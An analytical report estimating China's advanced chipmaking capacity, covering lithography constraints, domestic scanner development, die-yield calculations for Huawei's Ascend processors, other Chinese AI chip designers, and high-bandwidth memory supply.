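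A factory's output depends on how many exposures each wafer needs, as well as how many scanners it has. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour for 600 productive hours a month, or 120,000 exposures. One scanner then supports 4,000 wafers a month if each needs 30 immersion exposures, but only 3,000 if each needs 40, so the factory loses a quarter of its capacity with the same machines.

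More steps also mean more chances to ruin a die. If each extra step spoils only 0.1% of dies, 100 extra steps spoil about 10%. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported 7 nm yields of under 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC. Multipatterning cannot explain the whole gap, because TSMC also began 7 nm production on DUV machines. SMIC's shorter experience and limited access to the best inspection equipment probably contribute.

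The direct financial cost is easier to bear. An ASML immersion machine costs nearly $90 million. If a factory spreads that over five years at 120,000 exposures a month, each exposure costs about $12.50, so ten extra exposures add $125 to a wafer. Masks, chemicals, additional etching and deposition, and lost dies add further costs. A company with state backing can pay for all this, but it has a harder time replacing scanner capacity, because its suppliers' governments may not let it buy more machines.

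Epoch AI thinks SMIC could use DUV lithography to make chips more advanced than the 5 nm class, but only with more complex multipatterning, lower throughput and greater process risk. Multipatterning has one advantage for China because it shifts part of the work from lithography to etching and deposition, where domestic suppliers are stronger.

### Purchases, stockpiles and state money

Chinese factories spent a record $49.5 billion on wafer-making equipment in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, and cut back in 2025. Goldman Sachs expects spending to recover from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $53 billion in 2027 and $60.7 billion in 2028. These totals include equipment for mature logic and memory as well as advanced logic. SEMI and Goldman Sachs may count spending differently, so the apparent 10% fall from 2024 to 2026 is approximate.

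Much of the 2024 peak in tool imports was stockpiling. CSIS reports that in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors to expect lower Chinese purchases while factories put to use what they had already bought. Many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. Capacity can therefore keep growing for a year or two after imports fall, and an analyst who treats falling imports as a sign of stagnation may underestimate growth.

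China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, then to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second. Export controls contributed to the fall, and so did Chinese chipmakers buying less while they put earlier purchases to use. Strong demand from the rest of the world also contributed, since it lowers China's share even when Chinese purchases hold steady.

China already has a large fleet of DUV machines. It imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. If each machine processed 3,000 wafers a month, an illustrative rate, SMIC would need only 20 to produce its estimated 60,000 advanced wafers a month. At half that rate, it would need 40.

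These figures suggest that the number of scanners in China does not limit advanced production today. Many of the 180 may be unsuitable for 7 nm work, and most of them probably belong to memory makers and mature-node factories that use them. But Chinese companies could move some to advanced lines if the government were willing to accept fewer chips of other kinds. As of June 2026, they could also still import ASML's NXT:1980Di, which is capable of 7 nm work, although Dutch controls restrict which factories may receive it.

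The main weakness of China's fleet of immersion lithography machines is maintenance. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and servicing the ones they already own. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have been preparing for this with third-party engineers and grey-market parts. A ban on new sales would slow growth, but an effective ban on servicing could reduce existing output.

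State funding makes it unlikely that money will be the first limit on growth. The third phase of China's national chip investment fund, Big Fund III, has about $47.5 billion, roughly what the country spends on chipmaking equipment in a year. The government is redirecting the fund towards lithography and design software. The equipment maker Naura alone received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the main US export controls.

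However, money has not yet produced a well-organised industry. In early 2026, the co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean called the Chinese chip sector "small, fragmented and weak" in a joint article. TrendForce reports that the sector has more than 180 makers of wafer-processing equipment. The signatories wanted the state to pool money and people to build a Chinese equivalent of ASML.

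### China's own scanners

Reports of Chinese lithography breakthroughs often treat a prototype, a machine that works in a factory, and volume production as the same achievement. "Volume production" can also mean either building many scanners or using them to make many chips, and the first can happen before the second.

| Machine | Prototype | Use in chip factories | Scale of manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
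| SMEE's dry DUV scanner, 90 nm class | Complete | Negligible sales | In production by May 2025 |
| Immersion DUV scanner from Yuliangsheng and Aishengna, 28 nm class | Complete | In testing at SMIC since 2025 | Plans for about 5 in 2026 and 20 in 2027 |
| EUV scanner from the Huawei-coordinated project in Shenzhen | Produces EUV light | No working chips | None |

The immersion scanner matters most for production before 2030. Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier, designed the version that SMIC began testing in 2025. It can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure, and the Tom's Hardware article *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool* reports that multipatterning could let it make 7 nm or even 5 nm chips. SMIC planned to start integrating it into a production line in 2027, after qualification tests.

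In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners. Potkin's Reuters article, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Aishengna, which has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Two state-owned shareholders back it with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion.

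Five machines a year is low for "mass production", given that ASML delivers about 130 immersion systems a year. The first Chinese machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for validation, and Potkin's source expects the machines to need more testing. Aishengna has not published their throughput or their overlay, which is how accurately they line up one layer on another. ASML's current flagship immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. At N+3's wire spacing of 32.5 nm, a machine several times less accurate would ruin most of its chips on the finest layers.

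Aishengna's machines also depend on Japan for many critical components, and supplier delays have limited 2026 output to about five machines. Factories need foreign materials too. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive chemical that immersion machines use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. A Chinese scanner that relies on Japanese parts and chemicals would protect SMIC from Dutch export controls but leave it exposed to Japanese ones.

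EUV is much further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets. More than 3,000 researchers work on the programme, and American Affairs counts about thirty organisations around Huawei that are working on advanced lithography. The government wants the prototype to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources think 2030 is more realistic.

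The light source is one of the hardest parts of an EUV lithography machine to build. In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) describes it as three to five years from mass production. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different design, while ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600. Each exposure needs a certain dose of light, so a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long as ASML's to expose the same wafer. A company with a good light source would still need mirrors, stages and software of similar quality, all working together for months at a time.

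Past announcements are another reason for caution. China's 2015 industrial plan aimed to make immersion machines in China before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. It missed the first target by more than a year, even if five machines count as production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* adds that earlier rumours of 5 nm capability proved false, and that China's 7 nm chips were made on stockpiled ASML machines. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is similarly cautious about the latest EUV claims.

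### When domestic lithography could matter

Epoch AI expects Chinese advanced lithography to arrive only after 2030, which would keep SMIC at the 5 nm class or worse for the rest of the decade. AI Futures Project supports this with a calculation that takes the time ASML or the wider industry needed to get from one milestone to another and adds it to the date when China reached the first. For example, AI Futures Project judges that Yuliangsheng's machine in 2025 was comparable to ASML's in 2007. ASML sold a scanner capable of 7 nm eight years after that, in 2015, and TSMC began selling 7 nm chips eleven years after ASML's 2007 machine, in 2018. The same intervals would take China to 2033 or 2036.

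| Milestone in China | From the state of current machines | From the start of national development |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale 7 nm production on domestic DUV | 2033–2036 | 2032–2038 |
| Large-scale 5 nm production on domestic EUV | 2037–2039 | 2038–2044 |

These dates depend heavily on the comparison used. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's machine to an ASML model from 2008, which would move the earliest DUV date to 2032. The bank UBS puts China's lithography in 2026 at about ASML's level in 2004, which would move that date to 2037.

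The method is also biased towards late dates. ASML's customers did not yet want 7 nm chips in the years after 2007, so ASML was in no hurry to print them. China knows which designs worked, can take apart ASML's machines, and has hired former ASML engineers. But ASML had excellent suppliers and worked closely with TSMC, while Chinese factories have avoided domestic scanners whenever they could get foreign ones. Because of these differences, AI Futures Project treats its dates as a starting point.

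Other forecasters are more optimistic about DUV. UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, though it thinks EUV is unlikely within a decade. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. The forecasts differ partly because UBS is predicting when China will mass-produce immersion machines, while AI Futures Project is predicting when China will use them to make 7 nm chips at large scale, which should come later. "Pre-commercial" is also a very broad term, since ASML had EUV machines that fit it from 2006 to 2019.

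In *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, Yu (2026) links China's capacity expansion, which the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES calls "near-frenzied", to a national need for control over critical processes. There are good technical reasons to expect China to catch up in chips sooner than in lithography, because its factories can make many more advanced chips without domestic scanners. SMIC has matched the density of TSMC's N6 without EUV, China has far more DUV scanners than its advanced lines seem to need, and its toolmakers are strongest in the etching and deposition that multipatterning requires.

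Yu's headline is plausible for chip volume but much less so for quality. With imported machines, China could greatly narrow the "chip gap" this decade in the number of 7 nm-class wafers it produces, but more DUV machines would not close TSMC's roughly twofold lead in transistor density.

A forecast to 2030 can reasonably assume, as its central case, that ASML machines will print nearly all of China's advanced wafers. The main upside risk is that SMIC could use Chinese scanners for the coarser layers of a chip and save its ASML machines for the finest ones. This would raise advanced output even if no Chinese scanner ever printed a critical 7 nm layer. If the 20 Chinese scanners due in 2027 each freed enough ASML time for 1,000 wafers a month, they would add 20,000 wafers a month, a third of SMIC's estimated capacity in 2026. SMIC would also need enough of every other kind of machine, and the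 Chinese scanners would have to be reliable enough to run all month.

### Signs of faster or slower growth

Tom's Hardware proposes the first three tests below. The rest follow from the limits on imports, inspection equipment and materials. Factory results from Aishengna's machines should count most when estimating output before 2030, and EUV announcements should count least.

| What to watch | Growth is speeding up | Growth is stalling |
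|---|---|---|
| Aishengna machines at SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT | They make wafers for sale, with published throughput and yield | They are still in validation at the end of 2027 |
| Aishengna deliveries in 2027 | Close to 20 | Still about 5, because of late components |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | It exposes a wafer before 2028 | It still produces only light |
| EUV light sources | Hundreds of watts for long periods | Short demonstrations at 15–100 watts |
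| Access to ASML machines | The Netherlands keeps licensing the NXT:1980Di | The United States and its allies ban servicing |
| Chinese equipment spending in 2027 | $53 billion or more, with a rising share for advanced logic | Below the $44.3 billion forecast for 2026 |
| Domestic share of inspection equipment | Well above 25%, including machines for 7 nm lines | Growth only in mature factories |
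| Chinese light-sensitive chemicals for immersion machines | Regular use on advanced lines | Market share still below 1% |

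## From wafers to working processors

Converting a wafer count into a processor count requires knowing how many dies fit on a wafer and what share of them work, known as the yield. Both fall as dies get larger, and yield falls so sharply that a designer can triple output from the same factory by choosing smaller dies.

### Dies per wafer and yield

A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

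$$N = \frac{\pi (d/2)^2}{A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where $N$ is the number of dies, $d$ is the diameter of the wafer and $A$ is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. This overcounts, because square dies do not fit neatly inside a circle. The second term corrects for the partial dies around the edge by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300 mm wafer and a 400 mm² die, the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies. Real counts are a little lower, because the saw needs lanes to cut along and the outer rim of the wafer is unusable.

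The simplest model of yield is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $Y$ is the share of dies that work and $D$ is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. If defects land at random, a die of area $A$ catches $AD$ of them on average, and the Poisson distribution gives $e^{-AD}$ as the chance that it catches none. Doubling the area of a die squares its yield, so a design that yields 50% would yield 25% at twice the size.

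Epoch AI works through an example with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has an area of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². If 70% of these dies work, the defect density is

$$D = \frac{-\ln 0.70}{1.37} \approx 0.26 \text{ per cm}^2$$

At the same defect density, only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. That size is close to the largest a chipmaker can produce, roughly 850 mm².

### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

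The same defect density gives very different results for Huawei's last two designs, each of which uses two logic dies.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | about 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Dies per 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die processors per wafer | 7 | 25 |

An Ascend 950 contains about 60% as much logic silicon as a 910C, but each wafer produces about three and a half times as many 950s as 910Cs. Huawei also gets more working silicon from each wafer, about 20,000 mm² with the 950 compared with 9,500 mm² with the 910C. At SMIC's yields, dies as large as the 910C's waste most of the wafer.

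TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise argues that Chinese designers in general could achieve reasonable yields and large volumes by using advanced packaging to join smaller dies. That would ease the concern TechInsights raised in March 2026 about low yields on N+3.

The gain depends on testing the dies before packaging. If Huawei paired untested dies, both would have to work, and only about 9 of the 71 pairs on a wafer would be good. With testing, it can discard the bad dies and combine the remaining 50 into 25 good pairs.

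### What 20,000 wafers a month could produce

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's Ascend dies to need at most 20,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month, a third of the estimated capacity for 2026. At 25 processors per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would make about 6 million processors a year before packaging losses. If 80% survive packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, that would leave 4.8 million.

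The die formula is also useful for checking other people's numbers. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". Even if every die worked, those wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies the size of the 910C's, so "millions" makes much more sense as an annual figure.

The defect density of 0.26 is a fairly weak assumption. It comes from a 70% phone-chip yield that Epoch AI chose for illustration and did not measure. That phone chip, the Kirin 9020, is also made on SMIC's N+2 process. The Ascend 950 uses the newer N+3, which has more steps and which SMIC has less experience running, so the defect density on N+3 could easily be higher.

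The Poisson model may instead understate the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster, so several may hit one die and leave its neighbours intact. With moderate clustering (a negative binomial model with a clustering parameter of 2), the same phone-chip yield would imply yields of 41% for a 400 mm² die and 26% for a 665 mm² die.

Reported yields partly indicate how many working processors each wafer produces. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* (Tsai and Li, February 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40% on N+2 and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. An earlier report put the yield of the 910C's predecessor, the 910B, at 20%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg has reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

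The table shows what each yield would mean for 20,000 wafers a month of Ascend 950 dies, before packaging losses.

| Assumption | Defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Processors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% yield on a phone chip | 0.26 | 18% | 35% | 6 million |
| Defect density about twice as high | 0.50 | 4% | 14% | 2.3 million |
| 20% yield at 400 mm² | 0.40 | 7% | 20% | 3.4 million |
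| 20% yield at 665 mm² | 0.24 | 20% | 38% | 6.5 million |
| 40% yield at 665 mm² | 0.14 | 40% | 58% | 9.9 million |
| 60% yield at 665 mm² | 0.08 | 60% | 74% | 13 million |

The highest result is more than five times the lowest, even though the number of wafers is the same. Even the lowest is above the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, when memory limits production.

The reported yields are hard to interpret because it is unclear what counts as a working chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* suggests that a fifth of 910B dies were perfect, rather than merely usable, and that Huawei could sell many of the others as slower versions. AI chips suit this approach because they contain many identical blocks, and faulty ones can be switched off. A 40% yield could therefore mean that 40% of dies are perfect, that 40% of dies are saleable, or that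 40% of packages work, and these imply different defect densities.

A reasonable estimate for 20,000 wafers a month is 2 to 10 million processors a year, with a rough midpoint of 6 million. The 13 million in the last row assumes that Huawei reached a target it may not have reached, and that N+3 performs as well as N+2.

These figures apply only to processors that use as much silicon as the Ascend 950. The Ascend 960 will probably need more, because Huawei's roadmap, as Epoch AI describes it, doubles performance on the same N+3 process. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now expects to have the 960DT version ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

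If the 960 has twice as much logic silicon as the 950, each package could hold four 400 mm² dies or two 800 mm² dies. A supply of 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 3 million processors a year with the smaller dies but fewer than 1 million with the larger ones, because only 8 of the larger dies on each wafer would work. Applying the 950's figure of 25 processors per wafer to 2027 or 2028 would therefore overstate production, even if SMIC adds wafer capacity on schedule.

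### The dies that came from TSMC

TSMC made some of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls. Huawei bought them through an intermediary, Sophgo, and Epoch AI estimates that it bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024. A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the stock was enough to make both 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

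At 14 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed more than 200,000 wafers to make as many, which is more than ten months of production at 20,000 wafers a month.

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies also makes its past shipments a poor guide to SMIC's yield. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These chips contain at least 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.5 million if a fifth of packages failed. TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years' production. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but the shipment totals would be the same even if it had made very few.

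In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI also models Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts as used up in 2026. Huawei may also have a reserve of dies made by SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had the memory to finish. Some of the 910Cs Huawei sells in 2026 could therefore contain SMIC dies made in 2025.

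A forecast for 2027 onwards should set the supply of TSMC-made Ascend dies at zero unless new evidence of smuggling appears. TSMC may still be helping Huawei indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has used shell companies to get its data-centre CPUs and network switches made at TSMC, which would leave more of SMIC's wafers for AI chips.

### The other Chinese designers

Huawei sells about half of China's domestic AI chips. The research firm IDC counted 1.65 million chips from Chinese vendors in 2025, including around 812,000 from Huawei, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. The Huawei figure is close to the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated from the supply chain. An estimate that covers only Huawei would miss some 840,000 chips, but these contribute less computing power, since Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI compute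 at about 80%.

TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, as chip counts for Nvidia and Huawei and percentages for the others. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the market, so the total was about 2 million. Figures marked "about" below are converted from percentages, at roughly 20,000 chips per percentage point.

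| Designer | Chips in 2025 | Chips in first half of 2026 | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | SMIC, plus TSMC dies from stock |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 | Not confirmed |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 | SMIC, N+2 process |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 | Not confirmed |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | about 60,000 | Not confirmed |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | No figure | Chinese, for the C600 chip |
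| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | No figure | Not confirmed |
| Moore Threads | No figure | No figure | Not confirmed |
| Biren | No figure | No figure | Not confirmed |

Most of the growth is at Huawei, which shipped just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025. T-Head's 140,000 chips are barely more than half of its 2025 total, so its sales may have been almost flat. Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon each sold well over half of their 2025 totals in six months.

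For Moore Threads and Biren, revenue is the only available guide. TrendForce's *China's AI Chip Makers Make Waves* reports that Moore Threads had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 147% more than a year earlier. Biren's revenue rose by nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million, according to *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026). That percentage is a poor measure of Biren's importance today because its revenue in the same six months of 2025 was only about $9 million.

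IDC counts chips by the company that sells them, so its totals do not show how many were made in China. A Chinese brand may sell chips from a foreign factory or from old stock, and those sales are not evidence of SMIC's output. MetaX's C600 is one of the clearer cases of domestic production. Ma reports that it uses an entirely Chinese manufacturing process and entered mass production in May 2026. Its successor, the C700, is still in development.

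Definitions of an AI chip also vary. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136%. This implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count, probably because IDC includes weaker chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that chips designed in-house by Chinese internet companies will take 23% of the country's AI server market in 2026. T-Head and Kunlunxin together had 11% of the market as IDC measures it in the first half. Applying one firm's growth rate to another's total would therefore be misleading.

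Cambricon's plans show the danger of treating targets as forecasts. Bloomberg reported that the company aimed to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its flagship Siyuan 590 and 690. IDC counted 116,000 chips sold in 2025, while *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an estimate of 142,000. Cambricon shipped about 100,000 in the first half of 2026, so it would need to ship about 400,000 in the second half to reach its target.

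Cambricon's accounts suggest it will fall well short. Its first-half revenue rose 108%, to 6 billion yuan. If full-year shipments also roughly double, they will come to between 230,000 and 300,000. TrendForce reports that ByteDance has pre-ordered 200,000 chips, so demand is unlikely to be the problem. Cambricon bought more materials in the second quarter, possibly to prepare for a larger second half, but it was also stocking up because prices were rising.

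### Dividing SMIC's wafers

Phone chips take up capacity on the advanced production lines that also make AI chips. Huawei shipped 46.7 million phones in China in 2025 (Peng, *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot*). A wafer holds about 459 dies the size of the Kirin 9020, of which about 321 work at a 70% yield. If all those phones used a chip of that size, Huawei would need about 12,000 wafers a month. Cheaper models may use older chips, which would lower this estimate, but Huawei also sells tablets and exports some phones, which would raise it.

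Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. The Ascend 950 changes that comparison, because a wafer that could make 321 phone chips can make 25 Ascend 950s but only 7 910Cs. Patel and colleagues also point out that China has little strategic need for SMIC to make phone chips, since Oppo and Xiaomi can still order theirs from TSMC. If Huawei gave up its phone chips, the 12,000 wafers could make about 3.6 million more Ascend 950s a year before packaging losses. That would badly damage its phone business, so a partial shift is more likely, and even that makes sense only if Huawei can get memory for the extra processors.

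The next table estimates how many wafers a month each use would need in 2026. It uses Epoch AI's Ascend volumes and assumes that 80% of packages work. The row for other designers is illustrative and assumes a million chips a year, each with as much logic silicon as an Ascend 950.

| Use | At 0.26 defects per cm² | At 0.50 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chips (46.7 million) | 12,000 | 17,000 |
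| Ascend 950 (1.07 million) | 4,500 | 11,500 |
| Other designers (1 million) | 4,000 | 10,500 |
| Total without new 910C dies | 20,500 | 39,000 |
| Ascend 910C (430,000), if SMIC makes all the dies this year | 6,500 | 31,000 |
| Total with new 910C dies | 27,000 | 70,000 |

At the lower defect density, all of these chips would use less than half of SMIC's estimated 60,000 wafers a month. This is hard to reconcile with Liang and Li's report of 15 chipmakers competing for limited 7 nm capacity. At 0.50 defects per cm², the chips would use from about two thirds of the estimated capacity to more than all of it, depending on how many 910C dies came from stock. A shortage would then be much less surprising.

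Poor yields are therefore a plausible explanation for the shortage, and Cambricon's reported 20% yield supports it. But SMIC could also have fewer advanced wafers than analysts think, or be using many of them for purposes missing from the table, such as laptop chips, server processors and test runs. Huawei may also be ordering more Ascend dies than it can use this year and storing them until it can get the memory, which could leave smaller designers short of wafers.

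## Counting the high-bandwidth memory

Huawei can turn any Ascend dies it has in storage into AI chips only when it gets high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to package with them. Most of its HBM so far has come from abroad, and Chinese factories are only starting to replace that supply.

### How memory makers build a stack

An HBM stack has eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the kind of memory that ordinary computers use, on top of a base die. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe the extra steps that stacking takes. The factory etches vertical holes through each DRAM wafer and fills them with metal, so that power and signals can travel up the stack. It then grinds the wafer thin, puts solder bumps on both faces, cuts out the dies and bonds them one above another. The vertical connections are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machine has to place each die to within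 a few micrometres. Because a finished stack is normally about 720 micrometres tall, adding layers requires thinner dies, which warp and break more easily.

One bad bond can ruin a whole stack. If each bond succeeds with probability $q$ and the stack needs $n$ bonds, the share of good stacks is roughly

$$Y_{\text{stack}} = q^{\,n}$$

If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of twelve-layer stacks work. At 95%, those shares fall to 66% and 54%. Small flaws can also add up over many layers, so real yields on tall stacks are lower than these figures.

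The DRAM dies are also harder to make. The vertical connections take up room, so SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4 memory from the same process generation. An HBM die is therefore nearly twice as large as an ordinary die of the same capacity, which makes it more likely to contain a defect.

The SemiAnalysis study *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35% of the DRAM dies for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 work and that 70% of the stacks built from good dies work, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. The study calls stacking the major obstacle, but under its assumptions die yield seems to be the bigger one. Perfect stacking would raise CXMT's output by 43%, while raising the die yield from 35% to 70% would double output.

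### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the US controls took effect, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. About 7 million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between the announcement of the controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline on 31 December. A 910C has 128 GB of memory in eight stacks of 16 GB, so the stockpile was enough for

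$$\frac{13 \text{ million stacks}}{8 \text{ stacks per chip}} \approx 1.6 \text{ million chips}$$

This is an upper limit. If a fifth of packages fail, the total drops to 1.3 million, and Huawei did not receive every stack. It had also used most of its share by the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's assumptions:

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China before the controls | 13.0 million |
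| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs (four each) and 610,000 910Cs (eight each), with 80% of packages working | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

At the same packaging yield, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. That estimate is sensitive to small changes in the inputs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 chips, compared with 410,000 if it received 90%.

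### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI matches each type of chip with compatible memory. The old Samsung stacks suit the 910C but are too small and too slow for the 950DT, which needs HBM3 or better.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | Huawei meets a reported shipping plan |
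| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and illicit foreign HBM | 430,000 | 280,000 from the stockpile calculation, plus 150,000 because illicit HBM in 2025 made the stockpile last longer |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | CXMT's wafer ramp and yields, and Huawei's share of the output |
| Ascend 950DT | Illicit foreign HBM | 80,000 | Illicit supply continues in 2026 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | |

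The illicit quantities are the most speculative. Epoch AI infers them from unexplained revenue at suspected sellers, converts that revenue into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result a scenario. The price may well be too low, because Chinese buyers can pay several times more for HBM through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. The 150,000 and 80,000 chips would fall to about 50,000 and 27,000, and the total for 2026 would fall by about a tenth.

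The largest row is also uncertain, for a different reason. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is a Huawei plan reported by Tom's Hardware, so half of Epoch AI's total depends on Huawei meeting that plan. The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million is also what Huawei expects to ship, so its agreement with Epoch AI's total is weaker support than it would otherwise be. IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026 is better evidence. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half, which is 60% more than in the first but plausible given its two new products.

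We can check the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM by starting from the number of wafers. CXMT mostly uses a process comparable to the one SK Hynix uses for HBM3. If it achieves the same density, each 24-gigabit die measures about 150 mm², and about 417 fit on a wafer. At CXMT's modelled yields, each wafer produces about 13 working stacks of eight dies. About 111,000 HBM wafers should have entered production early enough for their memory to end up in 2026 chips, which would give 1.4 million stacks.

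Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. With four stacks in each 950DT and 80% of packages working, Huawei could make about 240,000 chips, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The exact match is partly luck. Both calculations use SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, so the match does not confirm that CXMT started that many wafers.

There is good reason to think Huawei will finish 2026 with fewer than 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM, possibly far fewer, even if the wafer count is right. Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3 and might skip that generation for HBM3E. In late October, CXMT was still up to two months away from limited HBM3E production, and most chips that use it will appear in 2027. The 950DT was also due only in the fourth quarter.

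### How fast Chinese HBM is growing

CXMT is already a large memory maker. Wang and colleagues expect it to have capacity for about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000, but they expect it to use less than a tenth of that for HBM. The first row of the table gives their estimates of its HBM capacity. The other rows are based on steady growth within each year, Epoch AI's figure of five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, and eight-layer stacks of 24 GB each.

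| CXMT | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers a month at year end | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| HBM wafers started in time for the year's chips | – | 111,000 | 385,000 | 726,000 |
| Working stacks at 25% yield | – | 1.4 million | 4.9 million | 9.3 million |
| Working stacks at 50% yield | – | 2.9 million | 10 million | 19 million |

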